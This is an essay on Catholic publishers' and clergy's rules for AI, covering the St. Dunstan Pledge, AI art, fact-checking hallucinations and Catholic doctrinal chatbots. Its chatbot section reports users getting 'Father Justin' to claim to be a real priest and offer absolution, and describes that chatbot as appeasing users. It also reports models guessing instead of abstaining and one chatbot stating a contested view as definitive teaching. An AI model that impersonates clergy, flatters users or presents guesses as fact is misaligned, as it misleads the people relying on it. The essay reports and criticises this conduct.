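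*On AI and Ministry*, an essay by a member of the clergy in Wisconsin, contains the most detailed criticism of the St. Dunstan Pledge. The essayist admires many of the signatories and agrees with most of what they promise, but would not sign, arguing that generative and non-generative AI can no longer be clearly separated. OpenAI's Whisper, which many transcription services use, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. Apple uses transformers for dictation and for the iPhone's autocorrect, and Word's grammar checker has been a neural network since 2020. When Google announced its MUM model, it said explicitly that the model generates language, and it put MUM into search well before AI overviews existed. A preacher who has signed the pledge may therefore be using the technology she renounced when she dictates a draft into her phone.

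The essayist is right about the engineering and that a preacher cannot tell from the outside which kind of program she is using. But signatories presumably care more about what the software contributes than about how it works. Whisper produces text that is supposed to match a recording. If someone asks ChatGPT for a sermon on the prodigal son, there is no recording to match, so the model has to supply the ideas and wording. The essayist's point about recommendations is weaker. YouTube's software selects videos that already exist, and calling the resulting list "novel content" is a stretch.

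The pledge could avoid this objection by ruling out software that supplies ideas or wording, rather than a type of technology. That would bring it close to the essayist's own proposal, which is to ask what a human being has to do and what people can responsibly hand off. The essayist says AI should never write the text a preacher delivers or invent anecdotes for it. It also should not write prayers or liturgies or take over pastoral conversations, and students should avoid it entirely while learning the craft. These limits cover more of ministry than the St. Dunstan Pledge does. But an experienced preacher may use AI to compile a reading list, to find out who has written on a passage, or to look for existing illustrations once she has settled her themes. The essayist is uneasy about having AI summarise research or help with interpretation, because the preacher might easily slip into letting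 it write.

Asking what a task is for often makes it clear whether AI is assisting a person or substituting for them. In Virginia Theological Seminary's *Final Statement April 2026* (2026), two Episcopal seminaries apply this test to coursework, saying that students should not use generative AI to bypass "the intellectual struggle" that an assignment is meant to cultivate. A student could still use it to format a bibliography without missing anything the teacher wanted her to learn. The test is less useful when people disagree about what a task is for. The essayist feels deeply that something that cannot pray should not write prayers, but admits to being unable to fully explain why.

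In *Is Using AI in Ministry Morally Defensible At All?*, Levenstrong (2026), a parish priest, offers the simpler formula that ministry should be "high-tech backstage" and "high-touch frontstage". He would welcome minimum training for ministers who use AI, but argues that a standard is altogether different from a ban. His formula works well for scheduling and accounts but less well for sermons, because a preacher does most of the thinking backstage. Mirus and Clark seem to have noticed the same difficulty, since they warn of "potential harms" even from AI as a "background tool".

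### A draft, a headline, a translation and a transcript

Crisis allows a columnist to have AI tighten a draft she wrote herself. Sammons compares this to using a human editor, and says in the podcast that his wife has edited his work for 20 years, while many of his writers cannot afford an editor. U.S. Catholic would expect the columnist to disclose the AI's help, and might decline the column if the editors thought that help significant. The Catholic Media Association requires disclosure when AI generates content, but it is unclear whether a sentence shortened by AI counts as generated content.

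Under the pledge, whether AI editing counts as assistance or substitution probably depends on which sentences it changes. A columnist loses nothing if AI turns "the bishop has taken the decision to close the school" into "the bishop has decided to close the school". But it might also turn "the bishop was wrong to close the school" into "the closure has raised questions". That is shorter too, but it removes her opinion, and if she lets the change stand, the software has substituted for her judgement as well as her wording. If she reads each change and rejects those she does not mean, she is still the author. If she accepts them all without reading them, she may not know what she has published.

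Headlines get more lenient treatment. U.S. Catholic will not rely on AI for editing but may use it for headlines under human oversight. Crisis's rule covers articles and does not mention headlines, which editors often write anyway. Read literally, the association's rule would require an AI label on any headline a chatbot wrote. A general notice on the publication's website might be enough, though, since Weber says publications should tell readers how they will and won't use AI. In *bless me father for i have sinned*, a pastor who also works in communications describes using AI for podcast titles and episode descriptions, usually with edits, but never for sermons.

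Headlines matter even though they are short, because many people read nothing else. An editor who prints "Bishop abandons school" instead of "Bishop closes school" is making a different accusation. An editor who chooses between ten AI suggestions still decides which accusation to print, and that looks like assistance with a small loss of craft. If software instead tries all ten on readers and keeps the one with the most clicks, nobody has made that decision. The pledge gives its signatories a good reason to object to that.

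Machine translation is an awkward case for Crisis because it keeps the author's ideas but replaces a human translator's judgment. An essay that software has translated from Spanish contains only human opinions, which is what Sammons wants to publish, but the author did not write the English, and translating goes well beyond tightening prose. U.S. Catholic would at least want to know that software had translated the essay. The Catholic Media Association lists translation among the tasks that AI can make more efficient, and expects a person to review the result. That person would have to read both languages, and a small newspaper may use software because nobody on its staff does.

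Whether the translation counts as substitution under the pledge seems to depend on the text and the available alternatives. The preacher at St. Clement's also imagined a refugee couple in Turkey who put an official letter through Google Translate because their appeal was due and they could not read the language. Nobody could reasonably tell them to wait for a human translator. A meditation on Advent is different because translating it involves interpretation. The Spanish verb *esperar* can mean either to wait or to hope, so a translator has to decide which the author meant or find English that keeps both. A publisher who leaves that decision to software has replaced some human thought, but may still be justified if readers would otherwise have no translation.

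Transcripts cause the least trouble because the speaker has done all the composing, and an editor who suspects a mistake can check the recording. The association lists transcription and translation as useful efficiencies, and even the St. Dunstan Pledge permits transcription, subject to the technical problem with Whisper. The same problem could affect even a careful contributor to U.S. Catholic, who must disclose "any generative AI use" and may not realize that dictation could count. But some transcription programs also tidy the talk, and many can turn it into an article. Once a 40-minute talk has become a polished 900-word article, the speaker is in much the same position as the writer whose outline became an essay. She supplied the thought, and she should read the result closely before putting her name on it.

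### A book of Bible stories from ChatGPT

In late August 2026, Bishop David O'Connell of Trenton, New Jersey, asked for his comments on *Chatting with the Bible* to be withdrawn. According to The Pillar, a Catholic news site, his endorsement was thought to be the first by a bishop for a book written almost entirely by AI. For the book, Joe Springer, a clinical therapist who used to teach university psychology, had ChatGPT write dramatic retellings of 70 Bible stories. He asked for about 400 words each and specified the tone and the connections to draw between the Old and New Testaments. After each retelling he added his own reflection, usually two or three sentences long.

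Springer wrote in the introduction to his book that using AI to write stories is controversial. He told The Pillar that he had gone over every story meticulously, editing where he thought ChatGPT had gone too far or could have put something better. He contrasted this with "AI slop", which he compared to a rotisserie grill in an old commercial that owners could set and forget. He said he did not write the stories himself because his own style is "pedantic" and academic, and because the book, which took a year with AI, would have taken him five or ten without it.

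Neither magazine would accept the retellings under its drafting rules. Springer did fairly well by the Catholic Media Association's standards, because he disclosed his use of AI and reviewed its output. Under the pledge, the book looks like a clear case of substituting AI for human creativity and expression. Springer might reply that ChatGPT replaced nothing because he could not have written engaging stories without it, but his estimate of five or ten years implies that he could have written the book slowly. The time he saved was time he would have spent writing.

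Springer compared himself to an orchestra conductor who guided the performers throughout. That is a fair description of his effort. He thought about the stories, so they are not simply what Pope Leo, in a passage The Pillar quotes, called "unthought thoughts". But the comparison fails on the point that matters most to Mirus and Clark, because the members of an orchestra, unlike an AI, are people who understand the music and put something of themselves into it.

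The endorsement shows how little a general disclosure can achieve. O'Connell praised Springer's "thoughtful reflections on the scriptures" and wrote that years of reading God's Word and working with clients had clearly inspired Springer's thoughts. This praise fits the short reflections well but not the retellings, which at 400 words each would total about 28,000 words, nearly all of the book. A diocesan spokesperson said the bishop had known of some use of AI, but The Pillar could not establish how much he knew. A press release had also inflated his comments into a "Catholic Church endorsement". The publisher apologised and blamed a miscommunication, and the diocese explained that O'Connell had never given the book official approval.

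More precise disclosure would probably have helped. Virginia Theological Seminary recommends that students state which tool they used, why and at what stage. With a notice in that form, such as "ChatGPT drafted the stories from my instructions; I edited them and wrote the reflections", the bishop would have known what he was praising. The notice would not have satisfied the pledge, but a reader could have used it to apply any of these rules.

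### Sacred images

The pledge covers artists as well as writers, and parishes have practical reasons to want AI pictures. In *Should you use A.I. for your church bulletin?*, Maraist (2026) reported in November that Catholic parishes increasingly use AI to make promotional flyers, as coffee shops and dentists do. A week earlier in *America*, Canta (2026) conceded in *The Catholic case against A.I. art* that AI art may be useful to parishes or publications on a budget, but argued that something is lost when people replace human creativity with artificial intelligence.

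Others have tried to describe this loss. Hunter (2026) argues in *AI art risks destroying our imaginations* that people lose their human connection to stories, songs and pictures, and with it a significant piece of who they are. Two days before the pledge appeared, Lee (2026) reported in *Pope Leo Calls to Save Art From AI* that Leo had spoken of a human "spark" that algorithms lack and authentic art preserves. Mirus and Clark give the same kind of reasons for text, and these reasons apply most obviously to pictures that people make for worship.

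The Little Catholic Box, an American retailer, sold a set of saint trading cards with AI-generated pictures. It described the set as extremely popular, but many customers were firmly opposed to the use of AI. The owner, Greg Johnson, said in Blaze Media's *A Catholic company was using AI* (2026) that AI had seemed "the fastest and cheapest way" to produce the cards with very limited resources. He had not fully understood the arguments against using it for sacred images, and he believes he will never win back some of the customers who objected.

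In June the company announced that it would stop using AI for its art and commission human artists, which would take longer and cost more. It cited the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* and wrote that AI can "never replace the human person". Johnson also mentioned research into the ethics of AI and the customers he had lost, so it is hard to tell how much the encyclical contributed. A company with no moral doubts might have made the same decision once enough customers complained. But the company also said publicly that it was bothered by the first set remaining on sale, even though it planned to sell the rest. That would be an odd thing to publicize if it cared only about revenue.

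In the February podcast, Sammons said that most people judge a work by the result and care little about the labour behind it. He had scrapped a full draft of one of his books and started again, and he doubts his readers care. He made an exception for opinion pieces, but not for fiction or much art. The Little Catholic Box is some evidence against him, although it is one company with devout customers, and Johnson gave no figures. People who buy pictures of saints may care about the maker in a way that poster buyers do not.

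The reasons against AI text only partly apply to AI pictures of saints. A picture of St Lucy on a card doesn't express its illustrator's thoughts in the way a column expresses its author's. Catholics also have an old account of sacred images, in which honour given to a picture passes to the person it shows. On that account, someone could pray before an AI picture of St Francis much as a mother could pray a prayer that a chatbot composed. Factories have printed holy cards and cast plaster statues for generations, and few Catholics think this makes the devotion of people who use them less real.

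But a person designed the original of the plaster statue. Icon painters traditionally pray while they work, and people who venerate an icon often value it partly for that prayer, which an AI picture cannot offer. The objection is therefore strong for an altarpiece, because the parish wants the maker's devotion too, and fairly weak for a drawing of a coffee cup on a flyer about doughnuts after Mass. Canta's remark about budgets also applies to the flyer, because a parish that can't pay an illustrator would probably have used stock clip art.

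Artists also have a financial complaint that does not depend on theology. Developers trained image models on people's pictures, often without asking them. Levenstrong, who defends using AI in ministry, concedes a similar problem with text. Licensing deals pay large publishers, but he sees no mechanism for paying the poet with a small press. Illustrators could make the same complaint, and the Little Catholic Box answered it directly when it started paying commissions.

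Photographs need a different rule because people treat them as evidence. U.S. Catholic will never use AI to edit a news photo, and the Catholic Media Association tells members not to distribute AI images that misrepresent reality. U.S. Catholic does let its staff use the AI features in ordinary software to change the background of an editorial photo. That seems too lenient, because the background may convey most of what is happening, as in a photo of a nun at a protest.

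Sammons is more relaxed than any of these bodies about pictures and videos made entirely by AI. He sees no problem with them if the maker labels them, and has enjoyed some. He will even call AI creative, in the limited sense that it makes new things. He reasons that God creates people, people create AI, and AI creates in turn. Because AI needs someone to tell it what to make, he finds the line between its creativity and the user's blurry. He still wants people to keep the hard, thinking part of creative work for themselves, and said that he had become more opposed to AI over the previous year.

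It can be difficult to say where assistance ends and substitution begins in a picture. The Little Catholic Box described its first cards as "prototyped using AI", a phrase that would also fit a company that generated a rough version of each saint and paid an artist to paint the final one. A writer who gives AI an outline keeps the plan and hands over the execution, while an artist who paints from an AI prototype keeps the execution and hands over the plan. The finished card shows human brushwork on a composition that no human imagined. Because the definition of substitution includes thinking as well as making, the artist has still handed over something important, even though she made every mark on the paper.

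## Checking facts that AI supplies

A columnist can write every word herself and still print a false date that a chatbot gave her. AI models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present a false statement as fact, and it usually reads as smoothly as the true statements around it. To address this, Mirus and Clark's pledge commits signatories to verifying AI-supplied research data in "non-AI-compromised sources".

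Hardly anyone in Catholic media would defend printing invented facts, but people disagree about how much checking is reasonable and what kind of source is good enough.

### How an error can confirm itself

Corroboration means confirming a claim from a source independent of the one that supplied it. Suppose two reporters work separately and each gets one date in ten wrong. Both will be wrong on the same date about one time in a hundred, and even then they will often give different wrong dates. If one reporter copies the other, they will always agree, and both will be wrong one time in ten. A reader who sees only the two articles can't tell whether the reporters worked separately.

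AI makes this kind of copying easy to miss. For example, a chatbot might give a parish volunteer the wrong year for the founding of a religious order, and she puts it on the parish website. A travel site for pilgrims repeats it. Later a columnist asks another chatbot, which searches the web, finds the travel site and gives her the same year. She then runs her own search and finds two pages that agree. She has done what most editors would ask of her, but both pages repeat the first chatbot's mistake. Asking a third chatbot wouldn't help much, because it may search the same pages or have learned from much the same text.

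How often this happens depends partly on how much published text comes from AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), by Jenna Russell and colleagues at the University of Maryland, estimates that AI wrote all or part of roughly 9% of about 186,000 articles from some 1,500 newspapers. The estimate relies on an AI detector, which can make mistakes. The researchers also examined 100 of the flagged articles by hand and found that only five disclosed any use of AI. A writer who checks a fact in a local newspaper may therefore be relying on AI text without knowing it.

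Some publishers disclose their use of AI. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* summarizes a research paper. A notice at the top says that AI generated the summary, that people lightly edited it, and that it may contain errors or omissions. According to its headline material, the best language models get facts wrong about a third of the time. A columnist who cited that figure to show that AI is unreliable would be relying on AI-generated text, but because of the notice she would at least know to check the paper itself.

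### What "non-AI-compromised" could mean

Sammons writes that he is "not even sure" what the phrase means, and the clause has several possible meanings that would require very different things of a writer.

It could mean a source that contains no AI-written text. That would exclude the Hacks/Hackers summary even if every sentence in it were correct. But a signatory would have to know how somebody else's article was written, and the Maryland figures suggest that publishers seldom disclose this. She would probably rely on publications with a stated policy against AI-written articles, such as U.S. Catholic.

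A stricter meaning would exclude any source whose makers used AI at any point. It would rule out an article if the reporter had software transcribe an interview, even if she checked every quotation against the recording. It would also rule out a Catholic newspaper's article if the paper had used AI to analyse parish statistics for it, which the Catholic Media Association's guidelines permit. Nobody outside a newsroom could verify that a source met this standard. Mirus and Clark also allow signatories some careful use of AI in the background, so under this reading one signatory might not be able to rely on another's article.

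Another possibility is to require a source that predates generative AI. This rule is much easier to apply, because a book printed in 1995 can't contain a chatbot's mistake. (A web page from 1995 is less certain, since someone may have edited it more recently.) A historian of the early Church could follow the rule with little trouble. But a Catholic news service could hardly operate under it, because no source from before ChatGPT's release in 2022 can confirm what Pope Leo wrote in May 2026.

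The most sensible reading seems to be that AI compromises a source for a particular claim when the claim may have come from an AI and nobody responsible has checked it, since "compromised" normally suggests damage and not mere contact. On this reading, the article with the machine-made transcript would be acceptable if the reporter checked her quotations. An article written entirely by a person would not be acceptable support for a date that its author got from a chatbot and did not check.

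U.S. Catholic's rule that staff check facts against primary sources comes close to this, and the magazine also promises to analyse AI-generated story ideas for "bias or untruth". "Primary sources" is a better phrase than "non-AI-compromised sources" because a writer who wants to know what a council decreed, for example, knows to read the decree.

### Sammons's comparison with Google

Sammons thinks the clause "goes too far" for a different reason. Writers have used Google for years and only sometimes verify what they find. For a book, especially an academic one, he checks his sources two or three times. For an internet article or a podcast, he generally trusts what Google turns up unless he has a reason not to, and he asks how AI research is any different. He accepts the likely objection that AI hallucinates, but says this is becoming less common and that he hasn't met a hallucination in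 months of using AI for research. So on a subject he already knows, he won't verify every claim unless he has a good reason to.

Much of this is reasonable, but the clause as written treats a casual detail in a podcast the same as a disputed figure in a history of the papacy. It also, oddly, requires a signatory to check a number if a chatbot took it from the Vatican's website, but not if she found it on an anonymous blog through Google.

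Still, a search engine differs from a chatbot in showing a writer where each claim comes from. She can easily tell a diocesan archive's page from a stranger's opinions about the Templars, whereas a chatbot may combine both in one paragraph without naming either source. When nothing online answers an obscure question, a chatbot may give her an answer anyway, but a search usually returns pages that are plainly about something else, so she knows she hasn't found one.

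The difference shrinks when an AI gives links. Catholic Review reported, for example, that The Washington Post's AI tool tells users to verify its answers against the sources it provides. A writer who opens the links and finds the claim there has done most of what the clause requires, often in less time than an ordinary search would take. But she does have to open them, since a link alone doesn't show that the page supports the claim.

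Google has also become more like a chatbot, since it often puts an AI overview above its results. Someone who googles a question and reads only the overview has taken research data from an AI, and a signatory who does this has a duty to check that data even if she didn't notice where it came from. Sammons is right that googling and AI research are hard to separate, but this could just as well be a reason to check Google more.

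Sammons's months without a hallucination are weaker evidence than they seem, because a person who doesn't verify every claim will notice only the false ones that look false. Knowing the subject helps with large errors but much less with small ones. A writer who knows Augustine well would catch a chatbot's claim that he denied original sin, but might not catch a wrong chapter number in *The City of God*. But Sammons edits an opinion magazine, whose readers tend to write in about mistakes, so he would probably have heard if AI were regularly putting false claims into his work.

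### How often models guess

Better evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test of factual knowledge, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number, that only an expert should know.

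The models take the test without web search or other tools. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. One sample question is about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is graded correct, "25" partly correct and "28.0" wrong. If a model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted.

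The firm then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false.

The rates now vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4% on the current version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. The table applies these rates to two imaginary models that each fail to answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, assuming no partly correct answers.

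| Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Share of the answers given that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 60 | about 2 | about 38 | 3% |
| 59% | 60 | about 24 | about 16 | 29% |

The last column matters most to a writer, because she sees the answers a model gives and can't tell which are guesses. Both models have the same knowledge. She could use the first with light checking, but more than a quarter of the second's answers would be false.

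Strong models can have high rates too. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, so it must have answered about 12 questions in 100 wrongly, more than half of the 21 it didn't get right. A very small model called LFM3-1.7B had a rate of only 8%. It probably knows far less than Claude, but a model can keep its rate low by declining to answer.

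Artificial Analysis (2025) gave a plausible reason for the guessing when it introduced the test. Most AI tests reward right answers and don't penalise wrong ones, so developers have an incentive to train models that attempt every question.

Sammons is right that hallucinations have become rarer, at least on this measure. The Decoder reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model, and Argon's is 4%. In April 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed for any model was 17%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is higher, at 59%, but the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because in October Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy.

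How much this should reassure a writer depends on which model she uses. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google launched Argon only to selected users, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports the same restriction for Argon's successor. So most Catholic columnists couldn't use the most cautious models when they first appeared. Developers' own figures don't help much in choosing a model. OpenAI's announcement of Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that the company later changed the number. A spokesperson said the company made the fixes so the numbers would represent its best estimate. Within a week, Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 51% for Astra. The two figures presumably count different things, but a writer who saw only the lower one might think she had much less to check.

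The test is limited evidence about Catholic journalism. Its questions are harder than most that a columnist asks, and none of its six fields is theology. The models in the test also could not search the web, as chatbots can, so a writer may well meet fewer errors in practice than the rates suggest.

Search doesn't solve the problem, though. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it evaluated, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics. Assistants usually have to look up recent news, so they probably had a good article available in many of these failures. The tests date from 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. The tests also covered news rather than doctrine, about which the companies behind Catholic chatbots make their own accuracy claims.

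Artificial Analysis's test also shows that the strictest reading of the clause would be impractical. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, people reviewed the results, and a Google model graded the answers. The firm chose that model because its grading agreed with human grading better than that of the other models it tried. If any use of AI compromised a source, a signatory writing about the dangers of hallucination could not cite the test's figures.

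### A quotation, a date and a summary

Signatories could keep the clause without much trouble if they read it as a duty to trace a claim to someone who was in a position to know, though the amount of work would depend on the claim.

Quotations from saints need the most suspicion, and did long before AI. Many Catholics have heard that St Francis of Assisi told his followers to preach the Gospel at all times and, if necessary, to use words. The line doesn't appear in his surviving writings. The closest passage is an instruction in an early version of his rule that all the brothers should preach by their deeds. A writer who got the famous version from a chatbot could easily find it in books by human authors, some of them decades old, and those books would satisfy a policy that required only that a source be free of AI.

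She should look instead for the place where the saint wrote it. If the chatbot names a work and chapter, this may take a few minutes in a library or an online collection such as Catholic Culture's collection of the Church Fathers. She should also read the sentences before and after the quotation, since theologians often state a view in order to reject it. The wording may differ from the printed edition because the chatbot may have translated the Latin itself. If so, she can quote the published translation. If she can't find the passage, she can leave it out or write that people attribute it to the saint.

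Dates are usually simpler to check. One good reference book is enough for a well-known event, and if a writer already knew the date, the chatbot has hardly "provided" it. This partly answers Sammons's point about familiar subjects. But the writer does need to check what happened on that date. Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026 and published it on 25 May. Either date a chatbot gives for the encyclical would match a real event, but a columnist who writes that Leo "released" it on 15 May is wrong. The Vatican's announcement is enough to settle the matter, while ten newspaper articles might not be if they all copied the same agency report.

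A summary of a Church document is the hardest of the three to check, because it contains many claims and can mislead by omission. For example, a summary that calls *Antiqua et nova* Pope Francis's letter on AI is wrong about the author. Francis approved the document, but two Vatican departments issued it, one responsible for doctrine and the other for culture and education. A summary might also drop the word "currently" from the Vatican's remark about AI and moral discernment, and anyone who had just read Leo's encyclical would find the altered version believable.

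The Vatican numbers the paragraphs of such documents, which makes checking manageable. A writer can ask the chatbot which paragraph supports each statement and read those paragraphs herself. Another Artificial Analysis test, built with the legal AI company Harvey, similarly compares AI-written legal work with the source documents. It gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, however good the rest is. An editor should probably be as strict about an article that tells Catholics what the pope teaches.

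But reading the cited paragraphs won't reveal what a summary left out. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to omit key facts when answering questions in a coding test, and the hallucination rate doesn't count these omissions. A columnist who mentions *Antiqua et nova* in passing can check just the relevant paragraph, but if her article is about the document, she has to read all of it and can use the summary only to decide where to start.

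## Chatbots that teach Catholic doctrine

A columnist who uses AI for research still decides what to print, but a Catholic chatbot answers users directly. When someone asks about purgatory, it produces several paragraphs of Catholic teaching within seconds, none of which a person wrote or read beforehand. *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (Ang, 2025) reports that users had sent more than two million prompts to Magisterium AI, probably the best known of these systems, by late April 2025.

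The pledge's title seems to describe these answers exactly, but it is less clear whether the pledge's promises apply to them.

### Whether the pledge applies

Catholic Culture addresses the pledge to people and institutions that produce Catholic media, and neither of the clauses that Sammons quotes mentions chatbots. The clause on inherent harm does include "conversation", so Mirus and Clark presumably object to some exchanges between chatbots and their users. But the duty they derive from it falls only on signatories, not on a teenager who asks Magisterium AI about hell.

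Suppose a Catholic publisher signs the pledge and then puts a chatbot on its website. The publisher has promised to corroborate AI research data it uses in "my published work". If the chatbot's answers count as published work, the publisher can't keep that promise, because the software generates each answer on the spot and no editor has time to check it. The publisher can keep the promise if the answers count as private replies, even while its website gives out far more unchecked AI text than its columnists could write.

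Treating a chatbot's answers as private replies fits the pledge's wording better, since people don't usually call a message to one reader a publication, but it fits the pledge's purpose much worse. The pledge's "conditions and clarifications" should settle the question.

### How Magisterium AI produces an answer

Longbeard, a private company that the Canadian entrepreneur Matthew Harvey Sanders founded and runs, launched the chatbot Magisterium AI in July 2023. "Magisterium" is the Latin term for the Church's authority to teach and for the teaching itself. The chatbot's page in Apple's app store advertises 90 free queries a week and a "vector database" of more than 28,000 Church documents.

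A vector database stores each passage as a long list of numbers, and passages about similar subjects get similar numbers. The software converts a user's question into numbers in the same way and picks out the passages whose numbers are closest. If someone asks whether a Protestant can be a godparent, the software should find the relevant canon even if the question and the canon share few words. A language model then writes an answer based on those passages, and Magisterium AI lists references with links at the end of the answer.

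In August 2023, Religion News Service reported that the system was limited to official Church documents. Ang found that it now also includes scholarly works. He thinks it needs more of them, because popes and councils have never ruled on most questions about Scripture or history. Brasch wrote in *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* that the model's only sources were 27,000 Church-related documents.

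That may be true of the references, but it is unlikely to be true of the model that writes the answers. Lily Abadal, the Florida philosophy teacher, pointed out in Public Discourse in November 2025 that there aren't enough Catholic documents to train a fluent language model. She wrote that the underlying model is a general one that learned from huge amounts of internet text. The Catholic passages influence the answer but don't fully control it. When Abadal asked Magisterium AI whether it could give false answers, it replied that it could, and that it might misrepresent Church teaching.

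Users also can't fully control the system. Ang asked it about blessings and told it to leave out *Fiducia supplicans*, the Vatican's 2023 declaration on the subject, but it cited the declaration anyway.

### MagisAI and Justin

Spitzer, who denies that generative AI is intrinsically evil, offers a free Catholic system called MagisAI. Its main purpose is to give evidence for Catholic beliefs and answer secular criticisms of them, on subjects from life after death to the Eucharist. Spitzer doesn't explain how it works, but he promises that it will not pretend to be human.

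In April 2024, Catholic Answers, an American organisation that defends Catholic teaching, launched a chatbot called "Father Justin" in the form of an animated priest. Users soon got it to claim that it was a real priest and to offer them absolution. Within days, Catholic Answers removed its title and clerical dress and called it simply "Justin", after the early Christian writer Justin Martyr.

The change did not fix Justin's other weaknesses. The atheist Alex O'Connor later questioned the chatbot until it contradicted itself. In *4 Rules for Christian Responses to AI*, Horn (2025) defended Justin on behalf of his employer, Catholic Answers. He said that Justin isn't really an apologist and only shares what human apologists have done, and that it tends to appease whoever is using it. This is a fair defence against O'Connor, but a tendency to appease is a serious fault in a teacher of doctrine,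 who sometimes has to tell people what they don't want to hear.

### How accurate the answers are

There seems to be no independent test of doctrinal accuracy comparable to Artificial Analysis's test of general knowledge. Sanders wants one, and Shiner (2026), in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*, reported his suggestion that a Vatican commission on AI, which Pope Leo approved in May, could help establish an authoritative Catholic benchmark. For now, the evidence on the chatbots' accuracy consists of a few questions that individual critics have tried.

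Ang put three hard questions to Magisterium AI in January 2025 and compared its answers with those of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Truthly, another Catholic app. One question was how Thomas Aquinas's defence of the death penalty fits with the *Catechism*'s current rejection of it. Magisterium AI explained that doctrine had developed and that modern states can protect people without executions. ChatGPT and Truthly did about as well, though Ang found Magisterium AI's answer better organised. Gemini declined to respond.

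Another question was about three papal documents from 1400 to 1489 that allowed certain abbots to ordain monks, although the abbots were only priests and canon law reserves ordination to bishops. ChatGPT answered that an abbot who was not a bishop could not validly ordain a priest. Ang objected that the Church has never declared the ordinations under these documents invalid. Magisterium AI suggested that popes had made exceptions to meet the needs of monasteries. Ang found this plausible, but the system cited nothing to support it. Its answer cited only the Code of Canon Law, the source a reader would need least.

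Ang's tests show how the system handles difficult material, but three questions can't establish how often it is wrong. He also judged the answers himself, with access to confidential material from Longbeard. The models have improved since then.

*The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching*, a Religion News Service opinion column, reports a less favourable result. The columnist asked Magisterium AI three times what the Church teaches about women deacons. It answered that the Church "definitively teaches" that women cannot be deacons, and that deacons represent Christ as head in the same way as priests and bishops. It cited two articles from a conservative academic journal.

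The columnist has the stronger case. Since 2009, canon law has distinguished deacons from priests and bishops on this point, and the final document of the Vatican's 2024 synod left the question of women deacons open. The columnist also found that Magisterium AI presented Church teaching on homosexuality and COVID-19 vaccines straightforwardly, so the problem may be limited to certain topics.

Unlike a hallucination, this error involves real journal articles, which a user can find by following the links. But the user might not realise that a journal article has no authority to settle doctrine, especially when the answer comes from something called Magisterium AI. More than 4% of the user feedback that Ang analysed asked for the system to distinguish between documents of different weight. He proposed, among other things, that newer Church documents should normally take priority over older ones.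 That would help with questions about the death penalty, but not with a recent article that goes beyond what the Church has decided.

### Sanders and the shortage of priests

Sanders told Crux, the Catholic news site that published Shiner's interview, that AI could be among history's greatest "vehicles for evangelization" and compared it to the printing press. Crux discloses that Longbeard has sponsored it for many years. Sanders believes Catholics have a moral duty to reach as many people as they can with the tools available. He also argued that bans only push people towards private AI accounts that nobody in the Church can see or influence.

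Sanders's fullest argument is *In Defense of Catholic AI* (2025), a letter to the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies* that replies to Abadal. He writes that billions of people have deep questions and that there is a severe shortage of priests and trained catechists. In his view, most people online are choosing between a Catholic chatbot and a secular one that may teach them that truth is subjective, rather than between Magisterium AI and a conversation with a priest. The journal published the letter one day after Abadal's article. Sanders heads the company behind Magisterium AI, so he is defending his own product.

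The argument for these chatbots is still strong. A woman who lives hours from the nearest parish may want to know whether the Church would baptise her after two divorces. She can ask a chatbot in her own language, at any hour, without telling a stranger about her marriages. A correct answer might give her the confidence to make the journey. It is hard to argue that she should have waited for a better form of conversation, since nobody was offering her one.

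The need is large, though perhaps less overwhelming than Sanders suggests. Answering the two million prompts at ten minutes each would have kept about 100 people busy full time from the launch until April 2025. Longbeard could hardly have hired that many. A worldwide Church could find 100 people, but it would be much harder to find them in dozens of languages and at every hour.

Horn defends Justin partly by pointing out that Catholic Answers helps millions through articles, books and videos, which it could never do through individual emails and phone calls. But this also shows that human authors can reach millions without a chatbot. When Ang asked why the Holy Spirit came only after Jesus had ascended to heaven, Magisterium AI gave him seven rather vague paragraphs. A Google search led him to a better two-paragraph explanation on the Catholic Answers website. The woman with two divorces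 might have more trouble finding an article about her exact situation.

Sanders also overstates the danger of secular chatbots, at least for questions about what the Church teaches. In Ang's test about other religions, ChatGPT quite faithfully explained the Catholic belief that salvation comes through Christ. But Sanders has in mind questions like "Is abortion wrong?", which don't mention the Church and might get a very different answer.

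He makes a stronger point when he says that AI systems reflect the worldview of their owners. "Whoever owns a system decides what it will and won't say," he told Crux. But Longbeard is also an owner, and its choice of sources affects what thousands of people learn about women deacons. If its system is built on another company's general model, that company's choices matter too.

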